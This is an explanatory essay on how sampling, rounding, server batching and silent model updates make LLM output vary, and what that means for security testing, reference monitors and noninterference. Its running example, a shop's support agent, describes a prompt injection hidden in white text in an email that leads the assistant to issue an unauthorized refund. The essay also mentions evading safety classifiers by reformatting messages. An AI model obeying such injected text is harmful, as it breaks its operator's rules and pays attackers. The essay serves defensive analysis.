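# Non-determinism in generative AI and the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability

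## The three security goals and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Such models run chatbots and coding tools, and many businesses now connect them to their own records and software, so a few words of model output can trigger a database query or a payment. Most of these systems are non-deterministic, which means that the same input to the same system, as the user sees them, can produce different outputs. Engineers also call them stochastic when a probability distribution describes the variation. This variation matters more in information security than in a chatbot's wording of a recipe, because people who make security claims, such as "this system does not disclose customer records to strangers", mean them to hold on every run.

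An online shop might use such a model to handle its support email. The assistant reads each incoming email, looks up the order, writes a reply, and can issue a refund or pass the case to an employee. Its two rules are to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it and to issue refunds only where the returns policy allows. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variable behaviour, uses a very similar assistant as its running example. Hydari and Iqbal write that, given the same customer message, the assistant may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend escalation to a human in a third. Any of these responses would be sensible, but the variation becomes a problem when some of the possible actions break the shop's rules.

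### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, section 3552 of title 44, describes information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, with the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including protections for personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and it also covers authenticity and nonrepudiation, which is the assurance that nobody can credibly deny a message or transaction that was theirs. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

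That last definition covers more than whether a server is running. Even if the server never goes down, a support mailbox is hardly timely if it takes three weeks to answer every email, and hardly reliable if it answers an email on Monday but returns an error for an identical one on Tuesday.

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), from the US technical standards agency NIST, defines what counts as losing each goal. It cites an older section of the US Code, which Congress repealed in 2014 and replaced with very similar wording. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption to people's ability to reach or use information or the system that holds it. "Disruption" arguably covers less than a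 failure of "timely and reliable" access, since an erratic service can be unreliable without being disrupted.

In the shop, confidentiality fails if a reply gives a stranger the delivery address on a customer's order. Integrity fails if the assistant issues a refund that the returns policy forbids, since the refund changes the payment record without authorization. Availability fails if a long, rambling email triggers repeated order lookups until the request times out and the customer gets no reply.

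NIST has agencies rate the potential impact of each loss as low, moderate or high, and a system takes the highest rating among the kinds of information it holds. In one of its examples, a purchasing system holds both sensitive contract data and routine office data, and the contracts make its confidentiality rating moderate. Likewise, home addresses would determine the confidentiality rating of the shop's assistant, even though it also handles a public returns policy. The rating does not include likelihood, so NIST tells agencies to combine it with separate information about threats and vulnerabilities. Non-determinism affects the likelihood but not the rating, because a home address is equally sensitive whether the assistant discloses it every time or once in a thousand emails. Even a single run can be an "incident", which the U.S. Code defines as an occurrence that jeopardizes one of the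 three goals without lawful authority, or that violates a security policy.

Both texts govern federal agencies, not web shops, but writers on AI security use much the same goals. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers' aims by availability, integrity or privacy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) keeps the traditional three goals and adds others, such as safety and accountability. It also broadens integrity to include the correctness of a model's behaviour and outputs. Under this definition, the assistant violates integrity if it misstates the shop's opening hours, even if no record changes. The statute's definition probably does not cover that error. The narrower definition has the advantage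 of not treating every factual error as a security failure.

### How a language model writes

A model works with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, typically at tens or hundreds of thousands. Before each step it receives a context, which for the shop's assistant would hold the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email, the results of any lookups, and whatever the assistant has already written in its reply. From that context the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

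pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. Dividing by T increases the differences between scores when T is below 1 and reduces them when T is above 1.

Suppose the assistant has received a complaint about a late parcel and is about to write the name of its next action. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only three candidate tokens, with invented scores of 3 for "lookup", 2 for "escalate" and 0 for "refund".

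| Candidate token | Score z | exp(z), T = 1 | Probability, T = 1 | exp(z / 0.5), T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup | 3 | 20.09 | 70.5% | 403.43 | 87.9% |
| escalate | 2 | 7.39 | 25.9% | 54.60 | 11.9% |
| refund | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5% | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Sum | | 28.47 | 100% (rounded) | 459.03 | 100% |

Halving the temperature reduces the chance of an unprompted refund from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 459. No temperature above zero can reduce it to zero, because the exponential of any score is positive. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. In a worked example with four candidate actions, Hydari and Iqbal show that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the most likely action from 63.7% to 45.3%, and the other three become more likely in total by the same amount.

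The software usually picks a token by sampling. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains that number. At T = 1, "lookup" covers the interval from 0 to 0.705, "escalate" covers 0.705 to 0.965, and "refund" covers the rest. A draw of 0.98 therefore produces a refund. At T = 0.5, the interval for "refund" starts at 0.998, so the same draw selects "escalate" and hands the case to an employee.

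Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that sampling from the full distribution can produce weird sentences. Each odd token is very improbable, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to matter. Operators can cut off this tail of improbable tokens. Under top-k sampling, the software keeps only the k most probable tokens. Under top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, "lookup" and "escalate" together reach 96.5%, so "refund" drops out and its probability becomes zero. This cutoff is a poor security control because it depends on the scores, which depend on the context, including the customer's email. A differently worded email could raise the score of "refund" enough to bring it back into the set.

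Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Users know it as temperature 0, which software typically handles as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding as fully deterministic, given the same context and model, but also as generic and repetitive, which is why most applications sample instead. Hydari and Iqbal add that the numerical environment must be fixed. Hosted services often fail to meet this condition, so some variation remains even at temperature 0. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee good choices. If "refund" had the top score for an email that called for a different response, the assistant would still pick it every time.

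Sampling can be perfectly repeatable. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random, and a number called the seed sets its starting point. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so two copies of a model with the same seed and identical weights, context, settings and arithmetic will produce the same text, token for token. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script for testing this with two copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, on an ordinary processor. They warn against equating "stochastic" with "unrepeatable", but also note that commercial services with a seed setting may promise only best-effort repeatability, since the underlying system can change.

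However the software picks a token, it appends the token to the context, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. One different token early on therefore changes the context for everything after it. The number of possible replies also grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations. That is too many for anyone to inspect.

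Finally, the server can affect the output. A shop that rents its model from a provider shares machines with the provider's other customers, and the server processes many requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently. The batch can change from one token to the next as some requests finish and others arrive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and that the size can affect the result of each request in it. The lab adds that no information leaks from one request to another. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the makers of a widely available serving program, explains that someone who submits the same prompt repeatedly can get different outputs because other people's requests share the batch. The shop controls its prompt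 and perhaps its temperature and seed, but not how many other customers are using the server.

### Agents, prompt injection and guardrails

The support assistant is an agent, a model that acts through software tools over several steps. The surrounding software reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The command to look up order A173 differs by only a few tokens from the command to escalate the dispute, so variation that would just change a chatbot's wording can change what an agent does.

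Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text arrives in outside content such as a web page, a document or an email. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An attacker might send the shop an ordinary complaint and add a line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, stating that the item has been returned and that the assistant must refund it now.

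A guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule meant to stop forbidden inputs or outputs. The shop could run a classifier over incoming emails to catch injected instructions, or use a rule that blocks any refund above a set amount. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking an agent's actions and their details before they run. Guardrails vary a lot in strength. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe attackers who get past safety classifiers by changing the formatting, script or language of a message while keeping its meaning. Few such filters would qualify as a reference monitor, the security term for a small, checkable component through which every access to a protected resource must pass.

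### One email, two outcomes

Suppose the email with the white line arrives on Monday, during a trial before launch. The assistant answers the complaint and ignores the hidden instruction, so the shop records that its assistant resists this attack. On Tuesday an identical email arrives and the assistant pays out, although nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the returns policy. Non-determinism is only part of the cause. The attack works only because the model can mistake a customer's text for the shop's instructions, and a perfectly repeatable assistant with the same weakness might have paid out on both days. But in that case, Monday's trial would have exposed the weakness. Instead, the shop accurately recorded what happened in the trial and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It is not obvious what a security claim should say when a system can handle the same email differently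 on two occasions. The shop could have written that the assistant resisted once, that it usually resists, or that a refund cannot go through whatever the assistant writes.

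## Why the same input gives different outputs

Several things could explain why the shop's assistant ignored a hidden instruction in an email on Monday but followed it on Tuesday. The software may have drawn a different random number, the provider may have changed the model overnight, or a slight difference in wording between the two emails may have mattered. People tend to call all of these causes "randomness", but they behave differently and need different remedies.

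### Non-determinism and its neighbours

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, point out that not all non-determinism is stochastic. Sampling is stochastic, so the shop can use the 3.5% chance of a refund from the earlier example to calculate how many refunds to expect from a thousand identical emails. But the load on the provider's server depends on the hour and on what other customers are doing, and the shop has no distribution for it. Cooper and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from applying probability to such behaviour may be unsound. They were writing about how engineers train models, and they treated a finished model as deterministic, but the warning seems to apply to running a model too. A thousand trial emails sent on a quiet Sunday night may not show how the assistant behaves when the server is busier.

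A deterministic system can still be sensitive to small changes in wording. Cooper and colleagues call the relationship between input and output "bumpy" when slight variations in the input can produce large variations in the output. An assistant that always refuses "please refund me" and always pays on "pls refund me" is bumpy but deterministic. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports measurements of both effects at temperature 0. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with exact repeats and 57% with slightly altered inputs. For Meta's llama3.1-8b, the figures were 9% and 27%. The higher figures also include some non-determinism, since the altered inputs went through the same variable systems, but the size of the gap suggests that wording mattered at least as much. All four figures count any difference in the text, however trivial.

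An update can change the output because it changes the system itself. If the provider announces a new model and the shop switches to it, nobody would call the new behaviour non-determinism. But if the provider replaces the model without changing its name, the shop sees a different output from the same input and apparently the same system. The shop cannot tell from two runs whether the difference comes from an update or from chance. A longer record might help, because chance variation goes back and forth, while an update tends to cause a lasting shift in behaviour.

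Finally, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats consistency as independent of correctness, since an agent can fail in the same way every time.

### What counts as the same output

Whether two outputs count as different also depends on the standard of comparison. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish three standards in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemical preprint against making models deterministic. Bitwise determinism requires every bit of the output to be identical and, implicitly, every intermediate value too. Distributional reproducibility allows individual outputs to differ as long as each kind of output keeps the same frequency. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or task result stay the same when the input is repeated and when it is changed slightly.

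Joshi and colleagues present these as running from strictest to weakest, but that order is misleading for security. An assistant with a constant 3.5% chance of issuing an unprompted refund meets the distributional standard perfectly, yet it pays about one customer in 28 for no reason. Bitwise determinism guarantees the same reply to the same email, but it doesn't constrain the reply if one comma is added to that email. The shop needs a narrow kind of semantic stability, in which the assistant may apologise in a hundred different ways but never varies on whose address it discloses or whether it may issue a refund. Outcomes may vary less than wording. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which extracted final answers, such as multiple-choice labels, were often much more stable than the text around them, though this is weak assurance for a rule that must hold every time.

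### Deliberate sampling

The most obvious source of variation is sampling, which operators choose to use and some methods depend on. Self-consistency, for example, samples several chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common answer, which would be pointless if every chain were the same.

In principle, operators can turn this source off by setting the temperature to 0, but not every model allows it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, had to make an exception for some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. With reasoning enabled, these models enforced a default temperature and did not accept 0. Leaving the temperature unset is also risky because defaults differ between providers and models and may change over time, according to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025). The shop's assistant could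 therefore become more variable even if nobody at the shop changes its code.

### Rounding, batches and near ties

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet outputs still vary, in part because computers round numbers. A floating-point number has an exponent, which lets it represent very large and very small values, but only a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer must round off whatever does not fit. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

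Language models often run in a compact number format called BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of the fraction, while the larger FP32 format stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding them in that order gives 1.0078125, but adding the 1 second gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

Random thread timing is rarely why the order of additions changes between two runs of a model, although it is the usual explanation. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, adds numbers in many parallel threads, which can finish in a random order. This timing affects the order of additions in an operation called an atomic add, in which each processor core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready. However, according to Thinking Machines Lab, the computation that produces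 a model's scores typically contains no atomic adds. Programmers can instead divide a long sum into pieces and combine them in a fixed order, for example. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit every time, despite the parallel threads and the rounding. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on automatically generated GPU routines, likewise describes unordered atomic adds as uncommon in modern inference, meaning the running of a finished model. One of the lab's examples of the mistaken explanation is a passage that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues, although their measurements do not depend on it.

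The order changes because the batch size changes with the server's load. *CoRun* (2026) explains that GPU libraries use the dimensions of a calculation, including the batch size, to choose how to divide the work. When the batch is large, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the library may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20 and then a sum of five, with rounding in different places. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would produce exactly the same results, but the shop controls only one request in the set. Thinking Machines Lab adds that models served from other kinds of processor have the same problem.

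*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the batch can affect a result. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the serving software chooses its settings for that step based on the number of tokens in the batch. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the method for adding up their partial results depends on how much data the batch sends. Cached text from earlier requests can also change how the software groups a request's additions. In the paper's tests, changing only the load on a widely used serving program changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%).

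Most rounding differences have no visible effect because they are too small to change which token has the highest score. They can matter when the top scores are nearly equal. With only two candidates, softmax gives the first a probability of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. A small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. This is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and about 0.01δ at p = 0.99, so the same rounding error changes the probability about 25 times as much when the candidates are evenly balanced as when one is nearly certain.

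Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern in real models. They ran four models of similar size on four types of chip, 50 times per configuration, and recorded the token probabilities until any run diverged. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Among the ten most probable candidates at each step, roughly 90% varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 90% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because about 90% of the candidates had probabilities below 0.1 and were unlikely to be chosen anyway.

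Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, so these small changes in probability affect its output only when they change which token ranks first. Yuan and colleagues show an example in two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding selected "have". After that token, the two runs had different contexts.

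Rounding can also change a sampled output even when the seed is fixed. In the shop's example, the intervals for "escalate" and "refund" meet at about 0.965, and a draw just below that point results in the case going to an employee. If rounding slightly raises the probability of "refund", the boundary moves down and the same draw results in a refund.

### One prompt, a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment that shows how these small differences build up. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end just before Feynman's place of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York"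 and 8 with "New York City".

That split explains little of the variety. The 8 runs that took the rarer branch can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the 992 runs that were still identical at the 103rd token must have produced at least 72 different texts. Most of the divergence therefore happened later, at other near ties. When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation in this setup. The experiment does not measure how often the meaning changed. In the one split that the lab describes, both versions correctly describe the same birthplace.

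Commercial services also vary, some more than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested two Anthropic models by sending them prompts ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When the answer changes too

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) provides more useful evidence about answers. The researchers tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's results across the 12 setups in BF16 for two sets of maths problems, AIME'24 and MATH500.

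| Model | Type | Accuracy, AIME'24 (percentage points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (percentage points) | Answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Two setups can also have similar average accuracy while solving different problems. In BF16, over 90% of this model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in the text across the setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Almost every other condition stayed fixed, so the comparison between formats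 is good evidence that rounding was responsible.

The gap between the two types of model is far larger for length than for accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the test's output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for ordinary ones. But reasoning models also seem to be more exposed to small errors. Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely next tokens often had almost equal probabilities, and a long chain of reasoning gives small errors many chances to change which token is chosen. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied about as much in the one reasoning model they tested as in the others, so its arithmetic was no noisier. The more likely explanation is that reasoning models have more near ties and write longer answers.

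Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. They measured slightly different things. Yuan and colleagues compared setups with different numbers of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used repeated runs on a single GPU with batches of 2 to 16. Each group offers an explanation, but neither tested it directly. For now, there seems to be no good basis for advising operators to reduce variation by changing the batch size.

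The effect of hardware is similarly unsettled. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on one type of GPU than on the other. Fu and colleagues found almost the same amount of variation on all four of their chips, though equally variable chips can still give different results from each other. Both groups used fairly small models (at most 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), so their figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

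### Silent changes to the model or the server

A company that uses a hosted model has little control over this hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says that successive requests are likely to go to different GPUs. The researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and recorded the probabilities returned for the next token. These probabilities fluctuated even though the prompt stayed the same and the measurement did not involve sampling.

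New drivers and software libraries can change the arithmetic in the same way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that even routines whose results don't depend on the batch can give different results on different GPU designs. A provider that moves its customers to newer chips may therefore alter some outputs without changing the model.

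Joshi and colleagues write that a provider may also silently put a new version of the model, or a variant with extra training, behind the same name. They add that OpenAI supplies an identifier called a system fingerprint to help customers track changes behind the service. It is useful for investigating an incident, but it does not restore the old behaviour. Ordinary variation in the outputs also makes a silent update harder to spot. If the shop's assistant has always answered a test email in several ways, a new answer is weak evidence that anything has changed.

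### Changing surroundings and accumulated state

For an agent, the email is only part of the input. On Tuesday the assistant's context may hold a newer order record, a note about Monday's complaint or a revised list of tools. Hydari and Iqbal observe that in such cases the model calls run under different conditions. The surrounding software also adds variation. If an order lookup times out, for instance, the program may retry it or pass the case to an employee, depending on how it handles failures. The customer sees one system, which may respond differently to the same email even if the model is perfectly repeatable.

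*DSLE* (2026), which turns fights from the video game *Dark Souls* into a training environment for agents, shows the effect without a model making decisions. The researchers started ten runs from the same saved game and repeated the same fixed cycle of attacks and movements in each, but deliberately left the game's timing and the opponent's behaviour uncontrolled. By step 12, the health of the player and the opponent differed between runs, and the runs lasted from 134 to 200 steps. A shop's order database is less volatile than a fight, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to the email.

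These differences accumulate because each action affects what the agent reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same programming task at temperature 0. The runs produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens and then diverged. With sampling on, runs typically diverged within the first few tokens. The researchers expect longer runs to be more likely to diverge in meaning as well.

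The divergence may not show up in the list of tools that an agent uses. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools from the arguments passed to them, such as an order number or an amount, and hypothesises that the sequence is much more consistent than the arguments. If that is right, a log of tool names could make an agent look more consistent than it is. The assistant might look up the order and issue a refund each time, but refund £20 on Monday and £200 on Tuesday.

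## What security practice assumes about repeatable behaviour

Security teams test a control before they trust it, rerun the failing case after a fix, try to reproduce attacks that outsiders report, replay incidents from logs, and compare outputs to see whether two systems are the same. According to the usual argument, non-determinism undermines security because all of these habits depend on behaviour that repeats. Written out, the assumptions are:

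1. A control that passed a test will behave the same way next time.
2. Rerunning the failing case can confirm a fix.
3. An attack that nobody can reproduce is not a live weakness.
4. Investigators can replay an incident from its logs.
5. Matching outputs show matching systems.

The shop's support assistant violates some of these assumptions much more than others, and a few were never safe to make about conventional software either.

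### The five assumptions and the support assistant

Programmers have good reason to trust a passed test. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a guide for developers, explains that a function which shares no data with other code must return the same value for the same input, so an automated test of it keeps passing until somebody breaks the code. In *Powerful but Unpredictable*, an interview published by FS-ISAC, a security body for the financial sector, Patrick Sullivan of the internet company Akamai warns that generative models break this expectation. The shop's assistant did so between Monday and Tuesday. Sullivan thinks auditors and testers need to see this happen on a screen before they fully understand it.

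Passing a security test was limited evidence of security even before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) discussed "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to test it. Anderson wrote that a team's failure gives no basis for calling the system secure, and that the only honest conclusion is that the state of its security is unknown. Even if the assistant were perfectly repeatable, Monday's trial would have settled very little beyond how it handles that one email. The trial did not settle that either, because the real assistant can respond differently to the same email.

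Confirming a fix is harder still. Suppose that after Tuesday's payout the shop instructs the assistant to ignore commands in customer emails. Staff rerun Tuesday's email and the assistant does not pay, but the unmodified assistant did not pay on Monday either. If it paid in one run out of ten before the change, a useless fix would still pass the rerun nine times out of ten, and the number of reruns needed to judge the fix depends on that rate. The shop might also discard a change that greatly reduces the risk because it happened to fail the rerun. These problems do not arise if the shop puts the fix in ordinary code. If the refund program now rejects any refund without a recorded return, a tester can send it the forbidden command directly and should get the same refusal every time.

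The third assumption fails completely. If a stranger reports the hidden instruction and an employee tries it three times without success, the shop may close the report, even though a weakness that appears one time in ten will usually not appear in three tries. This assumption was already doubtful for conventional programs, which can have faults that appear only when two operations happen to overlap. People kept it because it saved staff time. The attacker can't reproduce the payout reliably either, but only needs to be paid once.

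If the log holds the email, the assistant's full output and every command it issued, investigators have a sound record of what happened. They can replay the recorded refund command on a test copy of the payment program and check that it issues the refund. But replaying the email to the model may not produce the same command, which makes it hard to find the cause. If an investigator deletes the email's lines one at a time until the refund stops, it may have stopped by chance. An exact rerun would also need the same random draws, batch and hardware, most of which the shop does not control.

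Matching outputs never proved that two systems were the same, since two programs can agree on every input anyone has tried and disagree on the next one. A new answer to the same input was useful evidence that a system had changed. The assistant's ordinary variation weakens that evidence, so the shop needs another way to establish which model ran.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and the main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run his own programs. To counter this threat, Anderson's study proposed a reference monitor rather than more testing. This component checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions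 in the cells. In the shop, the row for the customer who placed order A173 would have "read" in that order's column and nothing in the columns for other people's orders.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The third requirement exists because the whole system's security depends on this mechanism, so it must be possible to establish that it works correctly "in all cases". Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a large operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, even on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions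 were too many to analyse completely. Several attempts to break into it had also succeeded.

Now suppose the shop has no such table. It gives the assistant access to every order and instructs it to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. The model is now the mechanism that decides access. It fails the tampering requirement because the customer's email sits in the same context as the rule, so the person requesting access can add text that changes the decision. A large model, with billions of parameters, is also far too big to meet the size requirement. The shop might meet the remaining requirement by writing software that passes every request through the model. But if the assistant chooses its own steps, it may check the customer's identity in one run and skip the check in another.

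Non-determinism makes the size problem worse, because testing every possible input once would still not be a complete test. But a perfectly repeatable model would fail the same two requirements, so non-determinism is not the main problem. Replacing the model with a proper reference monitor would still leave a gap, because Anderson assumed that the system had already identified each user correctly. A stranger who forges a customer's email address may still get that customer's row in the table.

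### Noninterference

A reference monitor controls direct access, but information can also leak through a system's behaviour. An assistant that never prints a customer's address might still answer differently depending on what the address is. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formalised the absence of such leaks as noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

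They model the system as a machine that is always in some state. One function takes the current state, a user and a command, and gives the next state. Another takes a state and a user, and gives the output that this user sees. Let w be any sequence of commands by various users, and let wᵤ be what user u sees after it. Let P(w) be the same sequence with every command by group G removed. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

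wᵤ = P(w)ᵤ

Suppose Ana is a customer and Ben is a stranger. To check the shop's system, we take any history of everyone's actions, delete all of Ana's, and compare what Ben sees in the two cases. If Ben asks for Ana's address, he must get the same answer whether she has ordered forty times or never used the shop. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example with a file. If the file did not exist at the start, and commands on it cannot interfere with a user, that user will always get the answer that the file doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it.

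This definition is for deterministic systems, because each function gives exactly one result. The support assistant can give Ben two different wordings after identical histories, so "what Ben sees after w" has no single value, and the equation can fail even when Ana has done nothing. On shared servers, deleting Ana's requests also changes the size of the batch, which can change the rounding in Ben's request and sometimes his reply. Strictly speaking, that is interference, even though nothing Ana wrote reaches Ben.

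A log of a single run also cannot establish noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that secure information flow can only be expressed by comparing runs. A log of Ben's conversation would show whether the assistant had given him Ana's address, but not whether some vaguer sentence depended on it. To find that out, the shop has to know what the assistant would have written with a different address in its records. If the system is repeatable, one more run is enough to test any particular alternative address, but if its output varies, the shop has to compare the distributions of outputs for the two addresses.

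### Noninterference when outputs vary

The simplest extension to non-deterministic systems compares possibilities. Researchers usually call the user with secrets High and the user without clearance Low. A system is secure in this sense if everything Low might see is possible whatever High does, so Low can never rule out anything High might have done. Two parts that are secure separately may not be secure once someone connects them. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) therefore proposes restrictiveness, a property that limits what users can infer and still holds when systems that have it are connected. Such a property would suit the shop, where a model, an order database and a payment program pass data to one another.

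Hiding High's inputs from Low is not enough to stop High from sending Low secrets. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong give an example from Wittbold and Johnson in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*. A program picks a random bit x and shows it to High. High then enters a bit y, and the program sends Low the result of x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Low sees a random-looking bit and learns nothing about y. But High can send Low a secret bit z by entering z XOR x, because the two copies of x cancel and Low receives z. If x is 1 and the secret is 0, High enters 1 and Low receives 0. Lowe (2004) describes two such threats, which he credits to A. W. Roscoe. Low may be a spy who tries to learn about High, which the XOR program prevents, or High may be a mole who wants to pass information to Low, which the program makes possible.

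O'Neill and colleagues follow Wittbold and Johnson in protecting High's whole strategy, which is the rule High uses to choose each input from what has happened so far. They also show that a small change repairs the program without removing its randomness. If the program no longer shows x to High, and x comes from a fair coin, Low's output has the same distribution whatever High does, so High can no longer exploit the randomness.

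A definition that considers only which outputs are possible has a more basic weakness, because it ignores how likely each output is. In another of their examples, a program reads a secret number. If the number is even, the program outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. If it is odd, the probabilities are reversed. Both outputs are possible in both cases, so the program passes. But if Low initially thinks odd and even are equally likely, seeing a 0 makes Low 99% sure that the number is even. O'Neill and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic version, based on a definition by Gray and Syverson, which requires every sequence of outputs Low could see to have the same probability whatever strategy High uses.

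The difference is large for language models. Sampling from the full distribution never rules out any token, so in principle every reply is possible in every context. An assistant that gave Ana's address to Ben in 99% of runs would therefore pass a test based only on which replies are possible, because an assistant that had never seen the address could also produce it by chance. Only the probabilistic definition is useful here, and it is very strict. Anything in the context can slightly change the token scores, so an assistant with Ana's address in its context would almost certainly fail when it replies to Ben, if only by a tiny amount. If the shop keeps her address out of that context, and nothing else in the system depends on it, the assistant can pass however much its wording varies.

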